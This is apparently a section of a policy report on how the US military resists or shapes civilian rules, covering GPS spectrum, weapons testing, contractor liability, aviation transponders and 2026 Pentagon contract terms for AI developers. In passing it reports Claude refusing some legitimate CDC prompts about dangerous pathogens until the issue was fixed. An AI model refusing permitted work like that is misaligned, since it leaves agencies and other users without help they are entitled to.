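In the band where Ligado's towers would transmit, the power needed to cause a 1-decibel loss also varied between classes of receiver by a factor of at least a million (60 decibels). Much of the problem was therefore in the receivers. The National Academies committee concluded that manufacturers could build a receiver for any GPS use that would work alongside Ligado. It also warned that basing a limit on existing devices rewards companies for making vulnerable ones.

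The committee expected most existing commercial receivers for general navigation, timing, phones and certified aircraft equipment to avoid significant harm. High-precision receivers, such as those surveyors and farmers use, were the most vulnerable. Terminals for the Iridium satellite network would experience interference up to 732 meters from a Ligado device.

The Defense Department's *Press Release on the NASEM Section 1663 Report* (2022) says the study "confirms that Ligado's system will interfere with DoD GPS receivers". The public part of the study supports this for high-precision equipment. For weapons and other military systems, the department told the committee that its own tests had shown harm to critical missions, but it released no supporting data, and the details are in a classified annex. The committee publicly agreed with the department that replacing vulnerable receivers could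 take too long, even with Ligado paying, because a new GPS receiver for a weapon has to pass long and expensive certification.

Based on the public record, the military was right about some equipment, but the wider warning about GPS was exaggerated. The military's claim about its own missions may also be right, though outsiders cannot check it.

Ligado still has not built the ground network. In October 2023 it sued the government for taking its property without payment, alleging that the Defense Department had refused to cooperate and was using the frequencies itself. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2025 and has since sought approval for AST SpaceMobile, a satellite company, to use its frequencies from 96 satellites. Opponents of that deal argued in August 2026 that it would make a ground network effectively impossible (Neenan, 2026, *Aviation Groups, Iridium Still Don’t Like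 Ligado-AST Space Mobile Deal*).

The lawsuit depends on whether a radio license counts as property. The Supreme Court wrote in 1940 that nobody was to have "anything in the nature of a property right" from a license. The trial judge thought Ligado could still have a right against agencies other than the FCC. On March 9, 2026, the Federal Circuit let the case continue but sent that question back for fuller argument. Ligado then raised its claim from $39 billion to $50 billion in a new complaint about secret Defense Department systems in its band (Neenan 2026, *Ligado Now Claiming $50 Billion in Damages By Defense Department*). On October 28, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a license carries no property rights (Neenan 2026, *DOJ Asks Judge to Toss Ligado Takings Case*).

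No court has yet decided whether the secret systems exist. If they do, the department had a reason to oppose Ligado besides protecting GPS. That reason could have been legitimate, but the public debate about receivers would not have covered it.

### How the Navy shares the 3.5 GHz band

Navy radar and commercial networks already share the 3.55 to 3.7 GHz band, called the Citizens Broadband Radio Service. The FCC ranks its users in three tiers. The Navy comes first, and nobody may interfere with it. Companies with local licenses, for which they paid more than $4.5 billion in total at auction, come second. Anyone else may transmit at low power on whatever is free, provided they don't disturb the first two groups.

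When a warship approaches a port with its radar on, sensors along the coast detect the radar and alert the privately run databases that assign frequencies to commercial transmitters. The databases then have five minutes to move transmitters in the affected area to another channel or suspend them. They can assign the frequencies again once the ship has left.

The Navy gave up little under this arrangement, because it kept priority and its radar didn't have to change. It also didn't have to tell phone companies where its ships were, since sensors detect them. The ships stay near the coast, so their radar rarely affects networks far inland. Commercial users bear most of the inconvenience, and some mobile companies dislike the model because it limits their operations.

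### Why Congress closed the band next door

The 3.1–3.55 GHz range just below is also full of military radar. NTIA looked at sharing it under a 2018 mandate and identified the top 100 megahertz as a good candidate, according to RCR Wireless News' *NTIA looks at more midband spectrum for potential sharing*. The FCC has since auctioned that part. Phone companies want at least some of the remaining 350 megahertz, from 3.1 to 3.45 GHz, and other countries have already opened parts of it to mobile networks.

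The infrastructure act of 2021 paid for a study of sharing the rest of the lower 3 GHz band. The Defense Department carried out the study itself and finished it in September 2023, and a redacted version came out in April 2024, according to Fierce Network's *DoD releases long-awaited report on lower 3 GHz* (2024). The department concluded that sharing was not feasible unless certain regulatory, technical and funding conditions were met. In particular, it wanted to operate a larger, faster version of the 3.5 GHz system itself. Officials said that leaving the band would take decades and cost billions of dollars.

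There are good technical reasons to think this band is harder to share. Some of its radars are on aircraft, which can appear over any part of the country and have a clear line of sight to many phone towers at once. The phone companies also want full-power networks, which are stronger than most of what operates at 3.5 GHz. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, replies that 5G already coexists with US military systems in this band in more than 30 countries, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Sharing of lower 3 GHz band in U.S. is unclear*. This is evidence that sharing is possible, although American forces may use their radars less, or differently, abroad. The comparison is hard to settle because parts of the study are redacted.

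Congress acted before the evidence was complete. The FCC's power to hold auctions had lapsed in March 2023, and several bills to restore it had failed. The law that restored it on July 4, 2025 requires the government to make 800 megahertz available to commercial networks. It also bars the FCC through September 2034 from auctioning 3.1–3.45 GHz or the 7.4–8.4 GHz band that military satellites use. Senators Mike Rounds and Deb Fischer had negotiated protection for the lower band. The Defense Department had, however, floated giving up 420 megahertz elsewhere.

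The military got less influence over the remaining bands than it might have. No agency received a "veto" over the frequencies NTIA picks or a formal role as co-leader of the studies, according to the law firm Wiley's *"One Big Beautiful Bill Act" Passes, Restoring FCC Auction Authority* (2025). Disputes over both issues had complicated earlier bills.

The ban went further than the department's own study, which had left room for sharing under conditions. It also came months before the first large tests of the new sharing system, due to begin in November 2025. Some members of Congress had wanted to protect the band only until the tests and studies were conclusive.

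In late 2026 the band was still closed to auction. NTIA was instead studying other federal frequencies, near 1.6, 2.7, 4.4 and 7 GHz, according to Telecompaper's *US NTIA begins study of federally held 4.4 GHz band for 6G reallocation*. Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA on Track to Finish Spectrum Study by December* that in October NTIA was on track to finish one of these studies by December and expected the FCC to propose auction rules soon afterward.

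### Open blocking and hidden weakening

The Defense Department said publicly that it opposed Ligado and wanted to keep its radar band, and Congress wrote the results into law. Of the three things that Carpenter and Moss ask an accuser to prove, deliberate action by the special interest is therefore the easy one here. It is harder to show that policy moved away from the public interest, because much of the evidence about interference is secret. With Dual EC, the NSA's intentions were harder to prove. Outside researchers could show that the design allowed a trapdoor years before a leak revealed the agency's plans.

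The military clearly influenced the Ligado case, but capture has not been proven. The independent review found harm to some receivers, and the company had other opponents, including Iridium and the Transportation Department, so the Defense Department may not have decided the outcome alone. Proof that the Defense Department was secretly using Ligado's frequencies would strengthen the argument for capture.

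The 3.1–3.45 GHz ban comes closer to weak capture. A ban that ended once the sharing tests succeeded would have met the military's stated concern with less loss to the public, but Congress chose one that lasts until 2034 regardless of the test results. However, elected legislators made the choice openly and can reverse it. The public's loss is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many customers the blocked networks would have had.

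The military's power over spectrum comes largely from already occupying bands that others want. It doesn't have that advantage with commercial AI models, which companies build and own. But it could raise classified objections to an AI rule, as it did to Ligado's network, and its allies in Congress could use the same annual defense bill to act on those objections.

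## What happens when the military tests its own weapons and is exempt from civilian safety rules?

The armed services judge their own purchases when they test new weapons. Civilian safety law often can't make up for a weak test, because parts of it exempt the military or protect companies that build to military designs.

### What the Army fired at the Bradley

The US Army introduced the Bradley fighting vehicle, an armored carrier, in the early 1980s to take infantry into battle alongside its tanks. Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer who monitored the Bradley's tests for the Secretary of Defense's office, wanted to know what would happen to the soldiers inside if an enemy hit the vehicle.

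Burton proposed testing the Bradley under combat conditions, according to presentation slides on Speaker Deck (2019). The Army would park one with its engine running and a full load of fuel and ammunition, which can burn or explode after a hit, then attack it with American and Russian weapons strong enough to destroy it. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory instead wanted to fire at individual components in measured steps and use computer models to assess the vehicle's vulnerability.

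They also disagreed about where to aim. Burton favored shots from random angles, while the laboratory preferred planned shots, which would save ammunition and avoid repeating results. The laboratory had a scientific case, since testing one component shows how it fails, and a vehicle that burns out leaves little to measure. But planned shots made the results depend on the laboratory's models being right about fires and explosions, and whoever chooses the aim points can avoid the dangerous ones.

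The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the first phase of tests in *Bradley Vehicle* (1986). According to the review, the official monitoring the tests had objected that the Army aimed shots away from critical areas. GAO concluded that the results did not realistically show the vehicle's vulnerability or the likely casualties. The Army had collected too little information and set test conditions that made the Bradley look safer. The Army's report also left out how many soldiers a hit would probably kill or injure.

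A second phase began in March 1986, but the Army suspended it because of a disagreement with the Defense Department, GAO reported that November. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) still found gaps. The Army planned to fire too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons to get statistically significant results, and its field trials included neither helicopters nor a mainly armored opponent.

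The Bradley improved. By 1990 the Army's changes included thicker armor, liners inside the turret to stop flying debris, and different storage for fuel and ammunition, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990). During the Gulf War's ground fighting in February 1991, 834 of the 1,730 Bradleys assigned to deployed units were the new high-survivability model, by GAO's count. It is hard to know how many of these changes the Army would have made without the dispute.

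Congress settled the argument largely in Burton's favor with a live-fire law in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1987. Before a major weapon system that carries people goes into full production, the Defense Department must shoot at a combat-equipped version with the kinds of weapons the system is likely to face, paying special attention to possible casualties. The defense secretary can waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

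The Bradley dispute meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture fairly well. Soldiers and the public needed an accurate picture of the danger, and the first tests moved away from providing one. The Army's intent is less certain, because the laboratory's confidence in its models could have led to the same tests.

### Who checks the testers

In 1983, Congress created an independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), inside the Defense Department but outside the services. Legislators worried that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025). DOT&E oversees live-fire tests and operational tests, which check whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications. A radio might transmit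 over the required distance, for example, but be useless to a soldier who can't work its buttons with gloves on.

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

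Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office had 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians. The order left it with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

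GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The group that covers land warfare went from 19 positions to four and had regained only one by January. The number of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though GAO found that several factors contributed to the drop. In August 2026, a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) responded to GAO's review and cited a news report of an 80% budget cut.

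Former senior defense officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*) that cutting the Pentagon's testing office could get weapons to troops faster but risked losing independent oversight. Speed matters because delaying a good weapon by a year for testing can also lead to deaths if troops need it that year, and an outside office may repeat work the services have already done. However, the office's partial recovery from 30 positions to 45 suggests that the original cut left it with too few people to meet its legal duties.

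The order's emphasis on "non-statutory" work could matter a great deal for AI. The law requires DOT&E to oversee major programs, mostly those above certain cost thresholds. Many AI tools are cheap by military standards, and the services can buy them through faster procedures for prototypes and rapid fielding. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track and classified programs. Without such a requirement, a smaller DOT&E has good reason to focus on ships and aircraft.

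AI systems also need operational testing more than most equipment does. Suppose a company trains software to pick out enemy vehicles in drone video, using mostly desert footage. The software could meet its specification on a desert range and then confuse trucks with tanks in snow. If the company updates the software every month, a test in March provides little evidence about the version that troops use in October.

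Military spending on AI is growing. Gledhill, in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, criticized the 2025 defense policy bill for proposing to loosen testing and cost-disclosure requirements. Supporters said the changes would improve efficiency and help innovation. The Pentagon had just awarded four technology companies contracts worth up to $800 million in total to develop military uses of their general-purpose models.

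### When the buyer's specification protects the seller

A company that sells a dangerously designed product usually risks lawsuits from people the product injures. The Supreme Court reduced that risk for military equipment in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988).

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, died in April 1983 when a CH-53D crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. Boyle's family argued that the emergency escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut once the helicopter sank. A jury found for the family, but an appeals court reversed because the manufacturer had built the helicopter to government specifications, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Covering the Contractors* (2017). The federal government also joined the case to argue for the manufacturer. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect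 under state law if it can show three things:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment matched those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

If Navy engineers study and approve drawings of a hatch that opens outward, and the manufacturer builds every hatch exactly as drawn, the first two conditions are met. But the manufacturer's own tests in a water tank might have shown that a copilot could not push the hatch open under water. If the Navy did not already know this, the copilot's family loses if the company told the Navy, even if a jury would have thought an inward-opening hatch was safer, but can sue if the company kept the results to itself. Without this third condition, the duty to warn, a company would have a reason to hide what it knew.

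The majority reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat performance, and that this choice belongs to the government. It expected contractors to raise their prices or refuse the work if juries could hold them liable for the design. Justice William Brennan dissented, noting that contractors had lobbied Congress for such a defense for years without getting one. The Court sent the case back instead of ruling outright for the manufacturer, because it was unclear whether the appeals court had applied the right standard.

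The defense can end a case before trial, as in *Determan v. The Boeing Company* (FindLaw). The parents of a service member who died in an Osprey aircraft crash sued three contractors, and the trial judge ruled for the companies.

Whether the government contractor defense applies depends on how closely the government specified the product. The justices gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number. If the hatches happen to open outward, the government didn't choose that feature, so the manufacturer would have no protection. By the same logic, a developer that sells the military an ordinary commercial AI model would have a weak claim to the defense, while one that builds a targeting system to detailed military requirements would have a much stronger claim. People harmed by the targeting system's design might then have nobody to sue, because federal law also blocks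 most suits against the government over such choices.

### The helicopter that was not broadcasting

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was on a pilot's annual evaluation flight with night-vision goggles.

The dispute that followed was about a system called Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, altitude and speed every second, much more often than radar updates. An aircraft with ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and can show pilots nearby traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, requires ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace but has not required ADS-B In.

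Some military aircraft don't have to broadcast their position. The FAA and the Pentagon agreed on an exemption in 2018, and Congress wrote it into the fiscal 2019 defense act, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). The FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) then excused sensitive government operations from transmitting. The agency issued it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. The military has a real security concern, because ADS-B signals are largely unencrypted and anyone can follow them on apps such as FlightAware.

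The exemption was not the main cause of the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, found that the probable cause was the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path (AIN, *NTSB Probable Cause Cites FAA Lapses in DCA Midair Collision*, 2026). The board also blamed failures in the Army's safety management. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), NTSB chair Homendy described a controller who had 12 aircraft on one frequency about 90 seconds before the collision. The controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but one of them pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words.

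The helicopter was transmitting through another kind of transponder, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that the helicopter's ADS-B Out equipment was also faulty and would not have worked even if the crew had switched it on. Homendy has said that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision.

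After the crash, the FAA and the Defense Department agreed that military aircraft in Washington's airspace would broadcast with ADS-B Out. The annual defense bill then threatened to undercut that agreement, according to AIN's *National Defense Act Undermines DC Airspace Safety* (2025). Section 373 required military helicopters on training flights around Washington to warn nearby aircraft of their position, but did not require ADS-B Out. A service secretary could also waive the warning requirement with the transportation secretary's agreement. Leaders of the armed services committees defended the section as a new safeguard, according to KSJD's *NTSB warns that defense bill could undermine aviation safety changes* (2025). Homendy called the section "an unacceptable risk to the flying public", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Who Thinks It's a Good Idea*. The bill became law on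 December 18, 2025.

That month the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have narrowed the military's exemption and required ADS-B In. The Pentagon had supported the bill but reversed its position one day before the House voted in February 2026. OPB's *U.S. House rejects aviation safety bill after Pentagon abruptly withdraws support* (2026) reported that it cited "unresolved budgetary burdens and operational security risks" without explaining them. The House voted 264 to 133 for the bill, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under fast-track rules. A Senate staff member told E&E News' *The Senate's air safety bill was on a glide path to success* that the Defense Department had used the same "playbook" several times. Because the bill fell short by one vote, the late objection may well have decided the outcome, although sponsors of a competing House bill also had doubts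 about the Senate's requirements.

The Army's own investigation then weakened the case for the exemption. The lead investigator recommended using ADS-B Out in and around Washington and in the airspace of the busiest airports, and carrying ADS-B In receivers over heavily built-up areas. The Army finished the investigation in May 2026 but did not publish it until October, after victims' families had distributed copies.

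On December 7, 2026, the transportation and armed services committees of both chambers announced a compromise on the ROTOR Act. Evaluation flights, routine flights and flights carrying other federal officials would no longer count as sensitive missions, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The FAA would have a year to change its rules, and auditors would check how agencies use the remaining exception. The deadline for ADS-B In would be 2031, as Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*. Neither chamber had voted on the compromise at the time, but its backers expected to attach it to a year-end package.

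The old exemption is a plausible case of weak capture. The Defense Department helped write it and then fought to keep much of it. A narrower version would have met the stated concern, because secret missions can stay hidden without hiding evaluation flights near a busy airport. But Congress approved the exemption openly, which counts against calling it capture.

### Do public agencies break civilian rules more often?

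Other parts of government also resist regulators. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities that do similar work under two US environmental laws. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

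The statistical models estimated the effect of ownership while controlling for factors including local poverty, earlier violations, facility size, differences between states and years, and, for the utilities, water source.

| Outcome | Public compared with private facilities | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of the air law | about 9% more likely | yes |
| Serious violation of the air law | about 20% more likely | yes |
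| Health violations of the water law | 14% more | yes |
| Monitoring violations of the water law | 29% more | yes |
| Any punishment for violating the air law | about 1% less likely | no |
| Fine for violating the air law | about 20% less likely | yes |
| Formal action for violating the water law | 3% less likely | no |

The 9% and 20% increases in air violations are each only about one percentage point, because most facilities comply. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other type of large air polluter to their analysis, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that public facilities break rules more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that regulators punish them less.

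Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private utility can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, but a public one needs elected officials to approve the money. Fines on a public agency are also paid with public money, and the Environmental Protection Agency can't threaten to put the Navy out of business. An agency that loses to its regulator can also turn to Congress. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation.

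The study is only indirect evidence about the armed forces. Most of its public facilities belonged to local governments, only 137 were federal, and Konisky and Teodoro did not analyze military sites separately. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky also cautioned against simplistic conclusions. A public hospital with an old boiler and no budget to replace it can break the rules without anyone trying to weaken them.

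### Interest, secrecy and haste

City waterworks have no military secrets or wars to prepare for, yet they broke the rules more often than private ones. Some of the military's resistance to outside rules may therefore be ordinary government behavior, driven by tight budgets and powerful allies. National security is needed only to explain resistance beyond what those causes produce.

Secrecy does not explain why the Army ran gentler tests on the Bradley, since it could have run harsh ones and classified the results. Secrecy does justify not broadcasting ADS-B on some military flights, but cost probably explains part of the resistance on the others, since the Pentagon mentioned its budget. Similarly, secrecy justifies only part of a military exemption in an AI law if the exemption covers routine office software as well as secret weapons.

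The stated reason for the DOT&E cut is speed, and it could be sincere. If the office's reviews delayed weapons that later worked well, a smaller office might serve troops better. If the delays came mostly from design faults that the tests exposed, the cut would speed up the delivery of faulty weapons and spare the services embarrassment, whatever Hegseth intended.

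## How do defense purchases set rules for AI developers?

The Army could dictate the Bradley's design because it was the main buyer. AI developers sell mostly to civilians, and their models exist whether or not the military wants them. In 2026 the Defense Department still tried to set terms for these companies through its contracts, and it blacklisted one that refused.

### A small customer with a long reach

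In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar agreements that summer.

Each ceiling allows at most $100 million a year. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, citing The Wall Street Journal. The full $100 million would be about 0.2% of that. The share was larger when the agreements began, because OpenAI's revenue almost tripled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). Even at the 2025 rate, it was less than 1%. The four agreements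 together allow the Pentagon to spend at most $400 million a year, under 0.04% of the $1.15 trillion national-security request.

Newer deals reach more people, though they aren't necessarily worth more money. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes GenAI.mil, a portal the department built for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. If the department paid OpenAI $20 a month for each of those 3 million people, the total would be $720 million a year, only about 1.4% of OpenAI's revenue.

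The true total is hard to work out. Claude also runs on classified networks inside Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir, so some of the money passes through other firms' contracts. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that OpenAI did not say what kind of contract it signed with the Pentagon in February 2026. Some of the Pentagon's AI projects appear only in classified annexes.

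The Pentagon would dominate the market for frontier models only if these figures were wrong by a factor of 20 or more, so "monopsony" is the wrong word. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy relies on "the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" that companies are already making. The military buys a version of technology that the civilian market pays for.

The department has leverage over AI developers because several of them sell similar models, so it can replace one that refuses its terms. It also has thousands of contractors, many of which buy AI for their own work. Anthropic told the court that a full ban on dealings with defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times what its own agreement with the department could pay in a year. Anthropic had an interest in a high estimate, but the government offered no evidence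 against it. The government also has legal powers that ordinary customers lack, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to supply what it needs.

### The "any lawful use" clause

AI developers publish usage policies, which list what customers agree not to do with a model. In a January 9 memo for the Department of War (2026), Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Under this clause, a vendor can't restrict government use beyond what the law forbids.

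Suppose the law allows an intelligence office to buy Americans' phone-location records from a data broker. A developer's policy against mass surveillance might forbid the office from using its model to turn those records into profiles of individuals. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the office could go ahead, and the developer could object only by arguing that the activity was illegal.

Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks this wording can cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms, so a model trained to refuse certain requests might be a problem for the department.

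Other parts of the memo put speed ahead of caution. The department should have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and this is a primary criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that no statute imposes, and the memo lists testing as a possible blocker. Hegseth had used the same distinction between statutory and non-statutory work to cut the Pentagon's independent test office. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means trying to make a model behave as people intend. That may be the right judgment for some military uses, but a developer whose model also serves hospitals could reasonably weigh the risks differently.

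### Anthropic's two red lines

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had won a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company had loosened its terms for military users, and by January 2026 it permitted them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without human control.

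In fall 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended its ban on lethal autonomous warfare by saying that Claude was not reliable enough for a use where a mistake could be grave. He defended the ban on surveillance on both technical and legal grounds, arguing that the model might collect more about Americans than the user intended and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. A developer knows better than its customers how its model fails, but it has no such advantage in judging whether surveillance law is adequate, although it is free to refuse the work.

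On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, according to an account the government did not dispute. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise the department would either label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as a necessity.

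Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal determination followed on March 3.

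Civilian agencies began dropping Claude on February 27, the day of Trump's post. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The federal personnel office blocked access, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, and the Treasury and State departments stopped using it. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

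More than 100 business customers sent Anthropic inquiries that the company described as expressing fear, confusion and doubt. The court record does not show that most of them asked to pause or cancel. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, so nobody found out how many would have left.

The government's behavior afterward is hard to reconcile with its alarm. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its formal letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the NSA was deploying Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model.

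### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was "rushed" and looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI's agreement covered the same two concerns as Anthropic's red lines, surveillance and autonomous weapons, but in Tillipman's analysis the two companies differed on who decides what the limits mean. Anthropic wanted outright bans that it could enforce. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use," with limits tied to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the government interprets. OpenAI says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood when it signed, but outsiders without the full text can't tell how that would work if a policy changed.

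Hundreds of OpenAI and Google staff signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, and a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's store. On March 2 Altman announced new wording, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

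Tillipman finds two weaknesses in the amended sentence. The phrase about applicable laws might limit the ban to surveillance that the government considers illegal. The word "intentionally" could also leave a large gap. For example, an analyst might ask the model to summarize a foreign suspect's messages and receive a detailed account of the suspect's American cousin. Even though the government would then have a file on the cousin, the ban might not apply because the analyst did not set out to monitor an American.

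OpenAI's technical controls may protect it better than its ability to sue over a breach of contract. It runs the model on its own cloud systems, controls the software that monitors and filters requests, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. A filter can stop a forbidden request before it does harm, whereas a lawsuit comes months or years later. But OpenAI also agreed in the contract to allow any lawful use, and it is unclear which provision would prevail if the filter blocked something legal. Altman told employees that the company does not get to make operational decisions. He hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer whatever the Pentagon wanted.

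Altman's remark explains the Pentagon's bargaining power better than the size of its contracts does. Losing 0.2% of revenue would not hurt OpenAI much, but refusing would give the work to a rival with fewer limits. A developer that cares about safety could therefore persuade itself to accept weaker terms because it thinks the alternative is worse.

### From one contract to government-wide terms

GSA proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases. The clause, still a draft when Tillipman wrote in March 2026, would bar an AI system from refusing to produce data or analysis because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This was the most direct route from the Pentagon's contracts to civilian AI, because it would extend a rule written for the military to software used by offices that handle taxes, benefits or public health.

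Civilian agencies also have a reason to want limits on refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Disease agencies routinely ask questions about dangerous germs that would look suspicious almost anywhere else. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. That fix supported one agency's legitimate work and was much narrower than a government-wide ban on refusals.

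In June 2026 President Trump went further than Hegseth's clause, which concerned what a vendor may forbid, and addressed what a vendor is able to do to military and intelligence systems. Section 2(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

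The policy's wording doesn't make clear which acts government approval can excuse. If approval can excuse any of the listed acts, OpenAI could keep filters that the Pentagon has accepted. If it excuses only modifications, a filter that blocks a lawful request might violate the policy even though both sides knew about it. Anthropic's arrangement would easily meet the policy's technical requirements, because the company can't access a Claude model once the military has it and its red lines were only promises in a contract.

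Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum, including subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects officials to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements.

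The memorandum also limits agencies in ways that favor the public, forbidding them to use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor speech and holding commanders responsible for complying. It calls for testing, with the NSA helping to write the methods. But it also orders Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. A contract whose limits depend on that directive is only as strict as the version that applies, so it matters whether OpenAI's deal really freezes the old one.

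### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws against it. The first, section 3252 of the military code, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers might tamper with Pentagon computers. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary could tamper with a national security system, for example by planting hidden functions, to spy on it or disrupt it. The second, section 4713, comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing.

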